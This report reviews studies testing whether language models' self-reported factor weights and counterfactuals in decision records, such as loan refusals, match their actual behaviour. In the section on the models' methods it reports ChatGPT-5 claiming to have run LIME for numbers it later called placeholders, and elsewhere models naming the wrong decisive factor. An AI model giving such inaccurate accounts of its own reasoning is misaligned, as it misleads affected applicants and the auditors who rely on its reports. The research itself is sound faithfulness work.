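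The case does show why a decision record should name who decided and who holds the file. Contestability points out that if a notice names only the intermediary, the applicant will send her questions to the company that did not decide. Two of her rights are also in tension. She had asked for her data to be erased, and both companies erased it during the investigation. This protects her privacy, but it probably also removes the material needed to check whether the refusal was correct.

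### What an audit of decision records would need

Complaints and fines can show what organisations send to people and what people object to, but rarely whether the stated reasons were faithful. SCHUFA's score is an exception, because anybody with the points table can check the sum. Someone who receives a plausible but false reason, like the one phi-2 wrote in the first section, may never complain. People may also not know that they can object. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch authority were unaware of their right to human intervention.

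An auditor therefore needs a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody disputed. For an American lender that uses a points rule, the sample, the points and the letters would be enough for a first check. The auditor could work out the principal reasons from the lender's chosen baseline, compare them with those given in the letters, and count how many applicants got the same few standard phrases. The auditor would have to ask applicants whether they understood the letters.

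If a language model wrote the records, the auditor would need considerably more:

| Material | What it allows the auditor to check |
|---|---|
| The application exactly as the model received it | Whether the values in the factor list are the ones the model used |
| The prompt, the decision schema and any blocked answers | Whether the model could have referred the case to a person |
| The same model version and settings, with permission to run altered cases | The revealed weights and the validity of each counterfactual |
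| The letter sent to the applicant | Whether the applicant got the reasons in the record |
| Staff overrides and later repayments | Whether the final decision is correct in the record, and whether the confidence is calibrated for approved loans |

Suppose the auditor samples 500 refusals by such a model. If an applicant was refused with a debt ratio of 40 and the record gives 30 as the counterfactual, the auditor changes the ratio to 30, leaves everything else the same and runs the case ten times. The counterfactual passes if, say, at least nine runs end in approval. If 50 of the 500 counterfactuals fail, the failure rate for all refusals is probably between 7 and 13 percent. The same altered cases can help show whether debt matters as much as its reported weight implies.

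The greatest obstacle may be time. Uber's automated deactivations ended in 2022, and the fine came in 2026. Over a similar period, a lender might have changed its model several times, or its supplier might have withdrawn the old version. Privacy measures can also be an obstacle, because an auditor cannot run a model on the hashes that Solozobov's schema stores by default. The lender would have to keep encrypted copies of the applications and a working copy of the model for as long as an applicant could bring a claim.

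## Tests of the factor weights that language models report

The factor weights that language models report match the models' choices better than guesses would, but models still often name the wrong factor as decisive. Training can make the reports much more accurate. A model that fills in a decision record has to decide and explain in the same response, and the most accurate reports so far come from experiments that did not require this.

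### Estimating weights from choices

A language model has no visible coefficients for debt or income, so researchers estimate them from its behaviour. The usual method has four steps:

1. Describe many pairs of options by the same few attributes, and vary the values from pair to pair.
2. Ask the model to choose one option from each pair.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the choices. This finds the coefficients that best predict which option the model picks, and these are the revealed weights.
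4. Ask the model how much each attribute counted, and compare the reported weights with the revealed ones.

For a choice between options A and B, the regression assumes that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability that the model picks A, each *d* is A's advantage over B on one attribute, and each *b* is that attribute's coefficient. The constant *b*₀ accounts for any tendency to pick whichever option comes first.

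Suppose a model has to choose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. One step on the scale counts as a difference of 1. The coefficients are invented, and *b*₀ is zero.

| Attribute | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | High | Medium | +1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Adherence | High | Low | +2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Safety | Low | High | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
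| Durability | Medium | Medium | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.8, which gives drug A a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^−1.8), or 0.86. Adherence has the largest effect on the choice. The probability would drop to 0.55 if the two drugs were equal on adherence, and to 0.65 if they were equal on efficacy.

The model may still name efficacy, which has the largest coefficient. That answer would describe its general priorities correctly but misreport what decided this case. Asking the model what mattered most doesn't distinguish between the two, so researchers have to decide which one they are scoring.

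The contributions in the table use the other drug as their baseline. A loan application has no second option to compare it with, so a lender would fit the regression to approvals and refusals of many applications and then choose a baseline, as it would for any other factor weight.

### Reports of trained preferences

A model can report accurate weights without any information about how it made its choices. If it reports that price mattered in choosing a hotel, it will often be right because price matters to most people. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) ruled out this explanation by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

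The study uses 100 invented settings, each with a character who makes one kind of choice. Macbeth chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each setting differ on five attributes. Each character has a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, so Macbeth is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (trained them further) on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training examples. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and a regression on these gave the revealed weights. These correlated with the random weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well.

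To collect the reports, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models more pairs of options in the same settings. They instructed each model to return JSON with an estimate of the weight it had given each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, and not to state a choice. They averaged ten such reports for each character.

| Correlation between reported and revealed weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
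| Trained preferences, reports from the original model | .10 | −.01 |
| Trained preferences, reports from the trained model | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Native preferences, before training on accurate reports | .46 | .40 |
| Native preferences, after training on accurate reports | .71 | .70 |

The first row is a control for guessing. The trained models had kept some of their old habits, so common sense might have helped them guess their own weights. If so, the original models should have been able to guess those weights too, but their reports were almost unrelated to the revealed weights.

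A correlation of .54 is well above zero, but it means the reported weights account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the revealed ones. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its revealed size would still have a correlation of 1.

To improve the reports, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on one correct report for each of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. This raised the share of variation accounted for to about 55 percent. The training used few examples, but it needed correct answers, which the experimenters had because they had chosen the weights. A lender would first have to estimate its model's weights in some other way.

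The last two rows of the table matter more to a lender, whose model would not usually have random preferences. In these rows, the models chose on behalf of 100 characters that had not appeared in the training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, so they relied on preferences they already had. Common sense may explain part of the accuracy, because a model could use the same everyday assumptions to choose the cereal and to describe the choice. It explains less well why training on other characters' random weights improved the reports so much.

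None of these tests reproduces a decision record. Plunkett and colleagues kept the choices and the reports in separate contexts so that a model could not read its choice and work out a reason to fit it. A decision record puts both in one context, so whichever the model writes first can influence the other. The experiment did not measure that influence.

### Where accurate reports come from

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have trained it, as a side effect, to describe Macbeth's weights correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) more readily interprets such results as introspection. It cites an experiment in which Wang and colleagues made a model risk-seeking solely by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. The model could still describe its new preference for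 risk.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that can't be reproduced from the input alone, and the model must represent those states as its own, not just use them. The paper credits Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls against guessing from the input, but notes that the models may still be drawing on stored knowledge rather than monitoring the decision as it happens.

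The difference would matter to a refused applicant. A model with stored knowledge could report that it weighs debt heavily, and be right on average, even if an odd phrase in this application had caused the refusal. Only monitoring of the particular decision would reveal the phrase's effect.

Singh and colleagues also show that researchers can easily mistake guessing for introspection. Earlier researchers had derived labels from a model's internal states and found that the model could predict the labels for new texts. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used only the input, and these did as well as the model. A lender could run a similar check by asking a different language model to guess the first model's weights from the applications. The self-reports would add nothing if those guesses were just as accurate.

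An outside analyst can even predict a model's behaviour better than the model can. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of their general behaviour, such as how much they flatter users, with measurements of it. Agreement between the two scored only 0.04 on average. When a model received its own measured history, its predictions scored 0.19, but an outside analyst with the same history scored 0.28. These results concern broad tendencies, not factor weights, but they suggest that an auditor would learn more by studying a model's past decisions than by asking the model about them.

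Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for where in the network accurate reports originate. They repeated the training on choices with open-weight Qwen3 models of several sizes. Early in training, the main version of the largest model (32 billion parameters) showed a correlation of .82 between its choices and the intended weights, but only about .25 between its reported and revealed weights. Later in training, these correlations were .92 and .83, although the model had never seen an example of a report.

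The smaller models learned to choose about as well, but they did not learn to report their factor weights accurately. For the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reported and revealed weights ended up negative, so factors with higher reported weights tended to have lower revealed ones. Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain this result.

This is a warning for lenders that fine-tune a model on their past decisions. Before the training, all the models except the smallest could report their preferences better than chance, but training on choices damaged this ability. Only the largest model began to recover it. A lender that checked only the decisions would not notice the damage. The danger may be smaller in practice, because real lending decisions are closer to common sense than random weights are, and because the largest model's reports did not collapse in this way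 when it could reason before answering.

Atkinson and colleagues suspect that how accurately a model reports its learned preferences depends on which layers store them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the later, more accurate version of the large model stored the preferences in earlier layers. The model's existing mechanisms for describing things may be better able to use preferences stored there. A model with 14 billion parameters and 40 layers could not report accurately after ordinary training, but its reports improved markedly when training was restricted to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

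They also measured which parts of the trained network mattered for choosing and which for reporting. These parts overlapped more in models with accurate reports, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08 in 32 matched pairs. This could become a way to check reports without reading them, but the two groups' ranges of scores overlap, so a low score for one model is only weak evidence that its reports are inaccurate. A model with accurate reports and a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a correct confabulator, which gives the right weights for reasons unconnected with its choices.

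### Naming the attribute behind a choice

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested models under conditions closer to those of a decision record. The models chose between two options, then named the most important attribute in the same line of output. The study did no fine-tuning, so their choices reflected priorities they already had.

The options were drugs, public policies or software, each with four attributes rated low, medium or high. In every pair, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so the choice involved a trade-off. Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without reasoning before the answer, for eight settings in total. For each setting and type of option, they fitted a regression to 4,800 answers and tested it on new pairs.

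The regression predicted 80.4 percent of the new choices, compared with 69.2 percent for adding up the ratings and 63.4 percent for counting which option was better on more attributes. The models' choices therefore reflected fairly consistent priorities. But the attribute that a model named matched the one with the largest contribution in only 61.0 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent expected from picking one of the four attributes at random.

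The following figures are averages over the three themes.

| Model | Match without reasoning (%) | Match with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5 | 78.2 |
| GPT-5-nano | 47.8 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3 | 69.0 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 56.3 | 43.6 |

Reasoning improved the reports of three models and worsened those of Ministral. Ministral's result is harder to attribute to reasoning, because its reasoning version is a separately trained model. The regression also predicted that version's choices less accurately, at about 65 percent, so its revealed weights are a weaker standard for judging its reports.

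Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions, which in the drug example above is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4. The models named a different attribute from the regression in 42.0 percent of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps, and in 11.0 percent in the quarter with the largest. A loan record that named debt when income mattered slightly more would be only slightly misleading. The mismatches in the quarter with the largest gaps are more serious, because the model passed over an attribute that clearly dominated.

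The models rarely named an absurd factor. In two control versions, Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label's border. The models named these attributes in at most 0.3 percent of cases, and according to the regression the attributes were decisive in at most 1.6 percent. A reviewer who looks only for absurd reasons would therefore miss nearly all of the errors.

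#### Scores for every attribute

A decision record needs a number for each factor as well as the name of the main one. In a second test, Freedman and Toni showed the models the same pairs in a fresh context and asked them to score each attribute from 0 to 1 by how decisive it was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the regression 61.3 percent of the time, nearly the same as in the first test.

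The scores were more consistent than the one-line answers. When the researchers changed the order of the information or ran the same problem again, the scores gave the same top attribute in 68.7 percent of comparisons, and the one-line answers named the same attribute in 62.4 percent. A lender that tested only whether the reported weights stayed the same between runs would see an improvement, although the weights were no more accurate.

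In the drug example, both drugs are rated medium for durability, so durability cannot have affected the choice and should score zero. But in three of the eight settings, the models gave such tied attributes a positive score in 87 to 89 percent of cases. The average score was about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for attributes that differed. The models apparently confused how important an attribute is in general with how much it counted in the particular choice. In three other settings, all with reasoning, the models almost always gave tied attributes zero.

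A lender could test for this confusion by including cases in which a factor cannot have affected the decision. It could also reduce the risk by stating in the prompt whether it wants coefficients or contributions, and which baseline to measure them from.

#### Influences with no field in the record

A record can also be wrong because something outside the factor list affected the decision. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) asked twelve models to recommend one of five invented hotels and return JSON with the choice before the reason. They randomly varied the order of the hotels and seven attributes, including price and guest rating.

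The importance of attributes in the models' stated reasons correlated with the attributes' effect on the choices at .59 to .85, depending on the model. These figures compare rankings over thousands of choices, so they do not show how often the stated reason for a single choice was right. The models tended to overstate the role of hotel brands, which they mentioned often although belonging to a chain changed the chance of a recommendation by only 1.8 percentage points. They also used the number of reviews and the position in the list without mentioning them.

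First place in the list was worth about 12 dollars a night on average, and roughly ten times that for one model. An accurate explanation of such a choice would have to mention the position, but a decision schema with a fixed list of factor names, like the one for the loan example, gives a model no way to report it. A lender that sends applications to a model in batches should therefore shuffle them and test whether the order affects the decisions.

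### Reported directions in loan decisions

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) tested models' reports about lending, using real loans from the American company LendingClub. They gave three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B) 21 facts about each loan and asked for the probability that the borrower would repay in full.

They calculated the revealed weights with SHAP, using four random orders of the factors. Each order needed 22 combinations of real and baseline values, and the software ran each combination five times, using a different typical borrower as the baseline each time. That makes 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls to the model for one application, or 110,000 for the 250 loans they analysed. A more general version of SHAP would have needed about 2,205 calls for each loan. One of Freedman and Toni's regressions used 4,800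 answers, about as many as SHAP would need for 11 loans. The regression then covers any number of further cases, although it assumes that each attribute has the same coefficient in all of them.

AlMarri and colleagues separately asked the models whether each factor had a positive, negative or neutral effect, and examined the answers in detail for two factors. For the sub-grade, LendingClub's own fine-grained rating of the loan, all three models' answers agreed with the SHAP values. For the debt-to-income ratio, all three reported a negative effect, but according to SHAP, high ratios raised Gemma's estimate of the chance of repayment. Gemma predicted repayment best of the three, so a model can predict well and still report a factor's effect inaccurately.

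A lender using Gemma could tell an applicant that high debt had lowered their score when it had actually raised it. The applicant might then spend a year paying off debt and get a lower score.

This is one contradiction in a small set of comparisons. The question about direction named a factor but no applicant and didn't ask about the model's own estimates, so an answer of "negative" may have been about debt in general. The SHAP values come from only four orders and five baseline borrowers. A simpler and more direct test would be to raise the debt ratio in one application, leave everything else the same and see which way the estimate moves.

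The three models are also small, a weakness shared by most of this evidence. Plunkett and colleagues used models from 2024, and Freedman and Toni used small models throughout. In these experiments, larger models often reported more accurately. GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5-nano, and among the Qwen3 models only the largest recovered its ability to report, but GPT-4o was hardly better than GPT-4o-mini. The strongest models of 2026 may be considerably more accurate, but a lender using one would have to test its accuracy.

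### How well people report their own weights

People's explanations of their own behaviour are also imperfect. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe what caused their behaviour and give plausible reasons instead. Later experiments tested the factor weights that people report, much like the tests on language models, with varying results. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues found in this literature is about .80, from a 2025 study by Adam Morris and others.

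Plunkett and colleagues conclude that trained language models, at about .75, report their weights about as accurately as humans. The models reached that figure only after training on correct reports, so it may be fairer to compare humans with the models' .54 and .50 before that training. The human figure of .80 is also the best result rather than a typical one.

The comparison still has a practical use. Lenders have long relied on loan officers to state why they refused someone, and nobody checks those reasons against a regression. A lender that replaces its loan officers with a language model can check the model's stated reasons by running thousands of altered applications through it, a task the lender could never have asked of its staff.

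### Whether the revealed weights are right

When reported and revealed weights disagree, a lender could object that the revealed weights are also estimates and that the model's reported weights may be more accurate. This is a good objection when the revealed weights are estimated from few choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) studied what people reward in AI responses and estimated each participant's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations. The two estimates correlated at only 0.021 on average, so for a single participant they were almost pure noise. The participants' reported reasons were far more repeatable, correlating at 0.55 to 0.76 between the same halves, although people can also repeat a wrong reason.

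Noise in the revealed weights also makes accurate reports look worse than they are. If two independent estimates of a model's revealed weights correlated at .80, even perfect reports would correlate with either estimate at only about .89, the square root of .80. An observed correlation of .54 would then correspond to a true correlation of about .60.

Researchers can reduce this noise much more easily for language models than for people, by asking for more choices or by using the probabilities behind each choice. Atkinson and colleagues used the probabilities, so they needed only 16 choices for each character. Probabilities distinguish a model that prefers A with a probability of 0.98 from one that prefers it with 0.52, although both choose A.

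Freedman and Toni answer the objection with three kinds of evidence. First, their regression predicted choices that were not used to fit it. It could not have predicted all of them, because the models were inconsistent. Across reordered and repeated versions of the same problem, the choices in two answers matched only 73.3 percent of the time.

They also tried two other statistical models. One allowed a two-step difference to count for more or less than twice a one-step difference. The other estimated the choice separately for each combination of differences, so attributes could interact. Any two of the three statistical models identified the same driving attribute in 93 to 96 percent of cases. The match with the attributes the language models named stayed between 60.5 and 61.0 percent. The choice of regression can therefore explain only a small part of the mismatch.

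The strongest evidence comes from changing the inputs. In three settings, Freedman and Toni took the 314 cases where the regression and the language model picked different attributes, and either removed each of the two attributes in turn or made the options equal on it.

| Intervention | Choice changed, regression's attribute (%) | Choice changed, model's stated attribute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the attribute | 59.2 | 36.0 |
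| Made the options equal on it | 59.6 | 30.6 |

When the models and the regression disagreed, the regression was the better guide. The attributes that the models named still mattered, since removing them changed about a third of the choices. Some of these changes would have happened anyway on a second run, but that affects both columns.

A regression can only measure the influence of inputs that the researchers varied, so a study that kept the hotels in a fixed order would not have revealed the advantage of first place. It also gives an attribute the same coefficient in every case. If a model usually ignores time in the job but refused one applicant because of it, a correct report of that reason could appear wrong.

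The SHAP values for the LendingClub loans had no comparable check on new cases. Some loan factors, such as the sub-grade and the interest rate, also rise and fall together, so the division of weight between them can be arbitrary. Gemma's contradiction about debt is therefore a good reason to test the model further, but it is weaker evidence than the 314 cases.

### Models built for faithful attributions

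Altering the inputs has its own problem. To measure how much the debt ratio mattered, software may delete it or replace it with an arbitrary value, but the model may never have seen an application like that. Its answer then shows how it handles an unusual application, which is not quite the same as how much the debt ratio counted in the original decision. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to solve this problem during training.

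Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which developed Steerling-8B, a language model designed to avoid this. The model was trained to fill in randomly masked tokens, so an input with a missing value resembles its training data. An auditor can mask the debt ratio and measure how much the score for "refused" changes.

The model also has a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts between its main network and its output. The score for each possible next token is a sum:

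score = contributions of the concepts + remainder

In an invented example, the score for the token "refused" might be 2.4, made up of 1.5 from a concept labelled "high debt", 0.6 from "short employment" and a remainder of 0.3. The contributions are exact because the model adds them to get the score, as the lender does in the loan rule. The remainder is the part of the score that the labelled concepts don't explain.

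The weakness is in the labels, which can mislead a reader even when the arithmetic is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Similarly, "high debt" could partly stand for the applicant's neighbourhood, and a notice based on the label would hide this.

According to its developer, Guide Labs, Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. That suggests a modest loss in performance, though Guide Labs has an interest in the result. A lender would have to use software to read the contributions from the model, because weights that Steerling-8B wrote when asked would still be `self_reported`, and the lender would have to test them like any other model's.

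## Tests of the counterfactuals that language models write

A counterfactual is easier to test than a factor weight, because running the model once more with the proposed change can show whether it reverses the decision. Language models asked for such a change usually give one that works but is far larger than necessary, and when asked for the smallest change, they usually give one that doesn't reverse the decision. The strongest models of 2026 do much better at explaining refusals that follow written rules, though they still make mistakes when several rules apply at once.

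### The test

The basic test has three steps:

1. The language model receives a case and decides it.
2. In the same conversation, the model writes an altered version of the case that it would have decided the other way.
3. The experimenters give the altered case to the same model in a fresh context, without the earlier conversation, and record whether the decision changes.

The fresh context matters because a model that can still read the request to reverse its decision may comply with it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open-weight models with and without the earlier conversation. The share of valid counterfactuals depended on whether the model could see that conversation, and it also depended heavily on the task. On school maths problems, fewer than one in ten counterfactuals from most of the models were valid.

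For a loan, validity alone is a low standard, because almost any lender would approve a rich applicant with no debt. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore also measured *excess distance*, which is how much further a valid counterfactual goes than the closest one that would have worked. They used Gower's distance, which scales each change by the factor's range, as in the earlier loan example, and then averages over all *p* factors:

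distance = (1/*p*) × sum of (change in factor / range of factor)

Suppose a language model's decisions happen to follow the loan rule exactly. With ranges of 100 (thousand euros), 80 (percentage points) and 20 (years), the refused applicant's closest counterfactual is a debt ratio of 30, at a distance of (10/80)/3, or 0.042. Here are four counterfactuals that the model might write:

| Counterfactual | Points | Valid | Distance | Excess distance |
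|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio of 30 | 360 | Yes | 0.042 | 0 |
| Debt ratio of 10 | 440 | Yes | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Income of 100,000, no debt, 20 years in the job | 800 | Yes | 0.700 | 0.658 |
| Debt ratio of 35 | 340 | No | 0.021 | Not calculated |

### Valid or minimal, but rarely both

To find the closest counterfactual, an experimenter needs to know how the model would decide every possible case. Mayne and colleagues made this feasible by using three small tasks. In one, the model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than 50,000 dollars a year. The 80 ages and 24 levels of education give 1,920 possible combinations. The other two tasks, on house prices and heart disease, each have four factors, with 1,600 and 1,936 combinations respectively. The predictions do not need to be correct, because the test compares the model only with itself.

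They tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. One prompt simply asked for a revised case that would get the other answer. Another asked for the smallest revision that would do so, and explained how to calculate Gower's distance. These are averages over the seven models:

| Task | Valid, any change (%) | Excess distance, any change | Valid, smallest change (%) | Excess distance, smallest change |
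|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97 | 0.13 | 36 | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96 | 0.36 | 20 | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98 | 0.36 | 27 | 0.02 |

When o3 was allowed to make any change, all of its counterfactuals were valid, but its excess distances on the three tasks were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. When asked to revise a house so that its price would exceed 1.5 million dollars, o3 chose the largest house in the data 46 percent of the time. This is like telling the loan applicant to earn 100,000 euros, clear all debt and stay in the job for 20 years, which would work but would teach the applicant almost nothing about the rule.

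When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models often changed the input too little to cross the decision boundary. On the income task, average validity fell from 97.1 to 36.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the highest validity on that task, at 67 percent, while the two DeepSeek models reached about 10 percent. Across all three tasks, the models found a closest counterfactual in 14.9 percent of cases, compared with 2.9 percent when any change would do. The excess distances in the last column are small, but they cover only the valid counterfactuals, many of which probably came from inputs that were already close to the boundary.

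### Why the models miss the boundary

Mayne and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the failure, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. The wording of the request did not explain it, since none of 20 versions of each prompt produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal. The use of Gower's distance did not explain it either. With three other measures, including the one that Wachter and colleagues recommend, only about 12 percent of the "smallest" counterfactuals were valid.

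A more serious possibility is that the model has no stable boundary to find. To check this, the researchers reworded the income question 50 times. The model's predictions changed only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4 percent of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 wordings.

Poor arithmetic could explain only some of the failures. When asked which of four houses was closest by Gower's distance, the models that reason before answering were right at least 98 percent of the time, and the others were right 58 to 72 percent of the time. Yet the reasoning models also failed to write counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal.

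The remaining explanation is that the models do not predict their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning about house prices and found no attempt to do so. The model reasoned about what makes houses expensive, and often wrote as if some other system would judge the result. When the researchers told it to consider at least five candidates and predict its own answer to each, validity rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and the excess distance grew slightly.

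Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. Training models to do this might help, as training did for the factor weights in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, but Mayne and colleagues did not try it. Their result concerns exact boundaries, so it is compatible with the more favourable finding of *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that self-explanations help people or programs predict a model's behaviour.

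All seven models are now out of date, and larger models do better on some tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit a text as little as possible so that their own classification of it would change. The texts were film reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative, and short passages that might or might not support a statement. Validity rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and the largest models reached 87 to 94 percent.

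These models succeeded even when asked for minimal edits, probably because some words in a review obviously matter. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes the verdict, whereas a loan application doesn't show the debt ratio at which a refusal becomes an approval. Kalyvas and colleagues also had no way to find the smallest edit that would have worked, so they measured only how close each edit stayed to the original.

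One of the study's prompts resembles a decision record that lists the factors before the counterfactual. The model first named the words behind its classification and then changed only those words. The edits became smaller and more often fell on words that human annotators had marked as important, but validity did not consistently improve. For the largest Qwen model, validity on film reviews dropped from 94 to 83 percent, even though a reader would have found these explanations more convincing.

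### Weights and counterfactuals in the same record

The record-matching experiment by Teofili and colleagues, described in the first section, came closest to testing a complete decision record, with factor scores and a counterfactual in one response. The experimenters used Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, and ten datasets covering products, restaurants and invented books. They tried three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

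The factor scores changed with the prompt. Teofili and colleagues compared the factor rankings from different prompts using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If one prompt produced the order debt, income, years in the job, and another swapped debt and income, tau would be 0.33. The measured tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. The main reason given for an applicant's decision could therefore depend on how a developer phrased the prompt.

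The faithfulness test involved removing the attributes with the highest scores, a few at a time, and measuring how quickly the model's matching accuracy fell. A smaller area under the accuracy curve indicates more faithful scores. The models' own scores gave areas of 0.15 to 0.32 for whole attributes, compared with less than 0.1 for post-hoc methods.

The language models' counterfactuals were valid in 63 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 82 to 100 percent for post-hoc methods. One of these methods, CERTA, reached 100 percent on every dataset because it copies values from another record into the original until the model's decision changes. For the loan applicant, it might copy the average applicant's debt ratio of 25, which would bring approval at 380 points. This change is valid but larger than necessary, and Teofili and colleagues did not measure this excess.

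#### Agreement between the two fields

They also checked whether the counterfactual changed the attributes that had received high scores, by measuring the changed attributes' share of the total score. If the scores for a loan record are 0.5 for debt, 0.4 for income and 0.1 for years in the job, the share is 0.5 for a counterfactual that changes only debt and 0.1 for one that changes only years in the job.

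For whole attributes, Llama's average was between 0.06 and 0.34, depending on the prompt. The averages for the two larger models ranged from 0.28 to 0.78, but the paper's chart and text are inconsistent about which did better. In every setting, fewer than half of the changed attributes were among those with the highest scores.

Correct weights and a correct counterfactual can identify different factors, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error. They can also match when both are wrong, because a model that writes both in one response can produce the counterfactual by changing whichever factor it has just scored highest. Weights and counterfactuals from post-hoc methods matched more often, but this is partly because CERTA calculates both from the same reversals.

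#### What the models said about their method

After the models had answered, Teofili and colleagues asked them exactly how they had calculated the scores and constructed the counterfactual. They collected 20 replies from each model:

- Claude consistently described a rule of thumb. Attributes on which the two records differed got positive scores and matching ones got negative scores, in proportion to their usual importance. For the counterfactual, it said it had changed the highest-scoring difference first. It added that it had not run a formal method.
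- ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run the post-hoc method LIME, and gave the formulas. In several replies, however, it admitted that the numbers were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a rule of thumb.
- Llama named a different procedure from one reply to the next, including word similarity, SHAP and alphabetical distance.

None of the models had run a formal method such as LIME, which requires running the model on many altered inputs and so cannot happen inside a single response. As with the `source` labels, the lender's program should fill in the `method` field. Otherwise, an auditor might see "LIME" beside numbers that nobody had calculated.

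### Refusals with several reasons

In more recent tests, a fixed set of rules makes the decision and a language model only explains it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family refused public housing because it has too much money and already owns a suitable home, either of which is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B's explanation mentioned only the money. The explanation was true, but if the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

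Arunkumar V defines a reason as a smallest set of facts that guarantees the refusal. An explanation can lead to a different decision only if it names at least one changeable fact from every reason. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 35 and, separately, anyone with less than 3 years in the job. The applicant fails both rules, so a counterfactual that changes only the debt ratio is invalid, however low the ratio goes.

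The experiment tested 20 language models on seven rule systems from US benefits and computer access control. Each model received the rules, the request and the decision. When several reasons applied, explanations from the five strongest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, contained enough facts to make approval possible in 92 to 99 percent of cases. For the smallest open-weight models, the range was 23 to 70 percent. When four or more reasons applied, the average for the five strongest models fell to 84 percent.

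In those figures, an explanation counts as successful if some change to the facts it names would work, even a change it does not suggest. Arunkumar V also ran the rules on the specific advice that 13 models gave when they addressed the person directly. The advice worked as written in only 8 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the model. The 13 included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna but not the three strongest models, which may give better advice.

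When the rules were left out of the prompt, the success rate of Gemma-4-31B, the best open-weight model, fell from 97 to 58 percent. A language model that refuses loans by its own judgement has no written rules to consult, so it is closer to the models in Mayne and colleagues' tests. A lender that does have written rules can easily improve results by asking the model to name every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the results of 14 open-weight models by 14 to 61 percentage points.

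Sometimes no valid counterfactual exists. In the three benefit systems, 45 to 86 percent of the possible refusals with several reasons could not be reversed without changing a fact such as citizenship. These percentages are based on all combinations of facts, not on real applicants. A decision schema that always requires a counterfactual would force the model to invent one in such cases, so the field should allow an empty value.

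### What a bad counterfactual costs the applicant

If the record gives a debt ratio of 35, the refused applicant may cut debt payments from 12,000 to 10,500 euros a year, apply again with 340 points and be refused again. The applicant has then lost time, and may also have turned down other lenders in the meantime.

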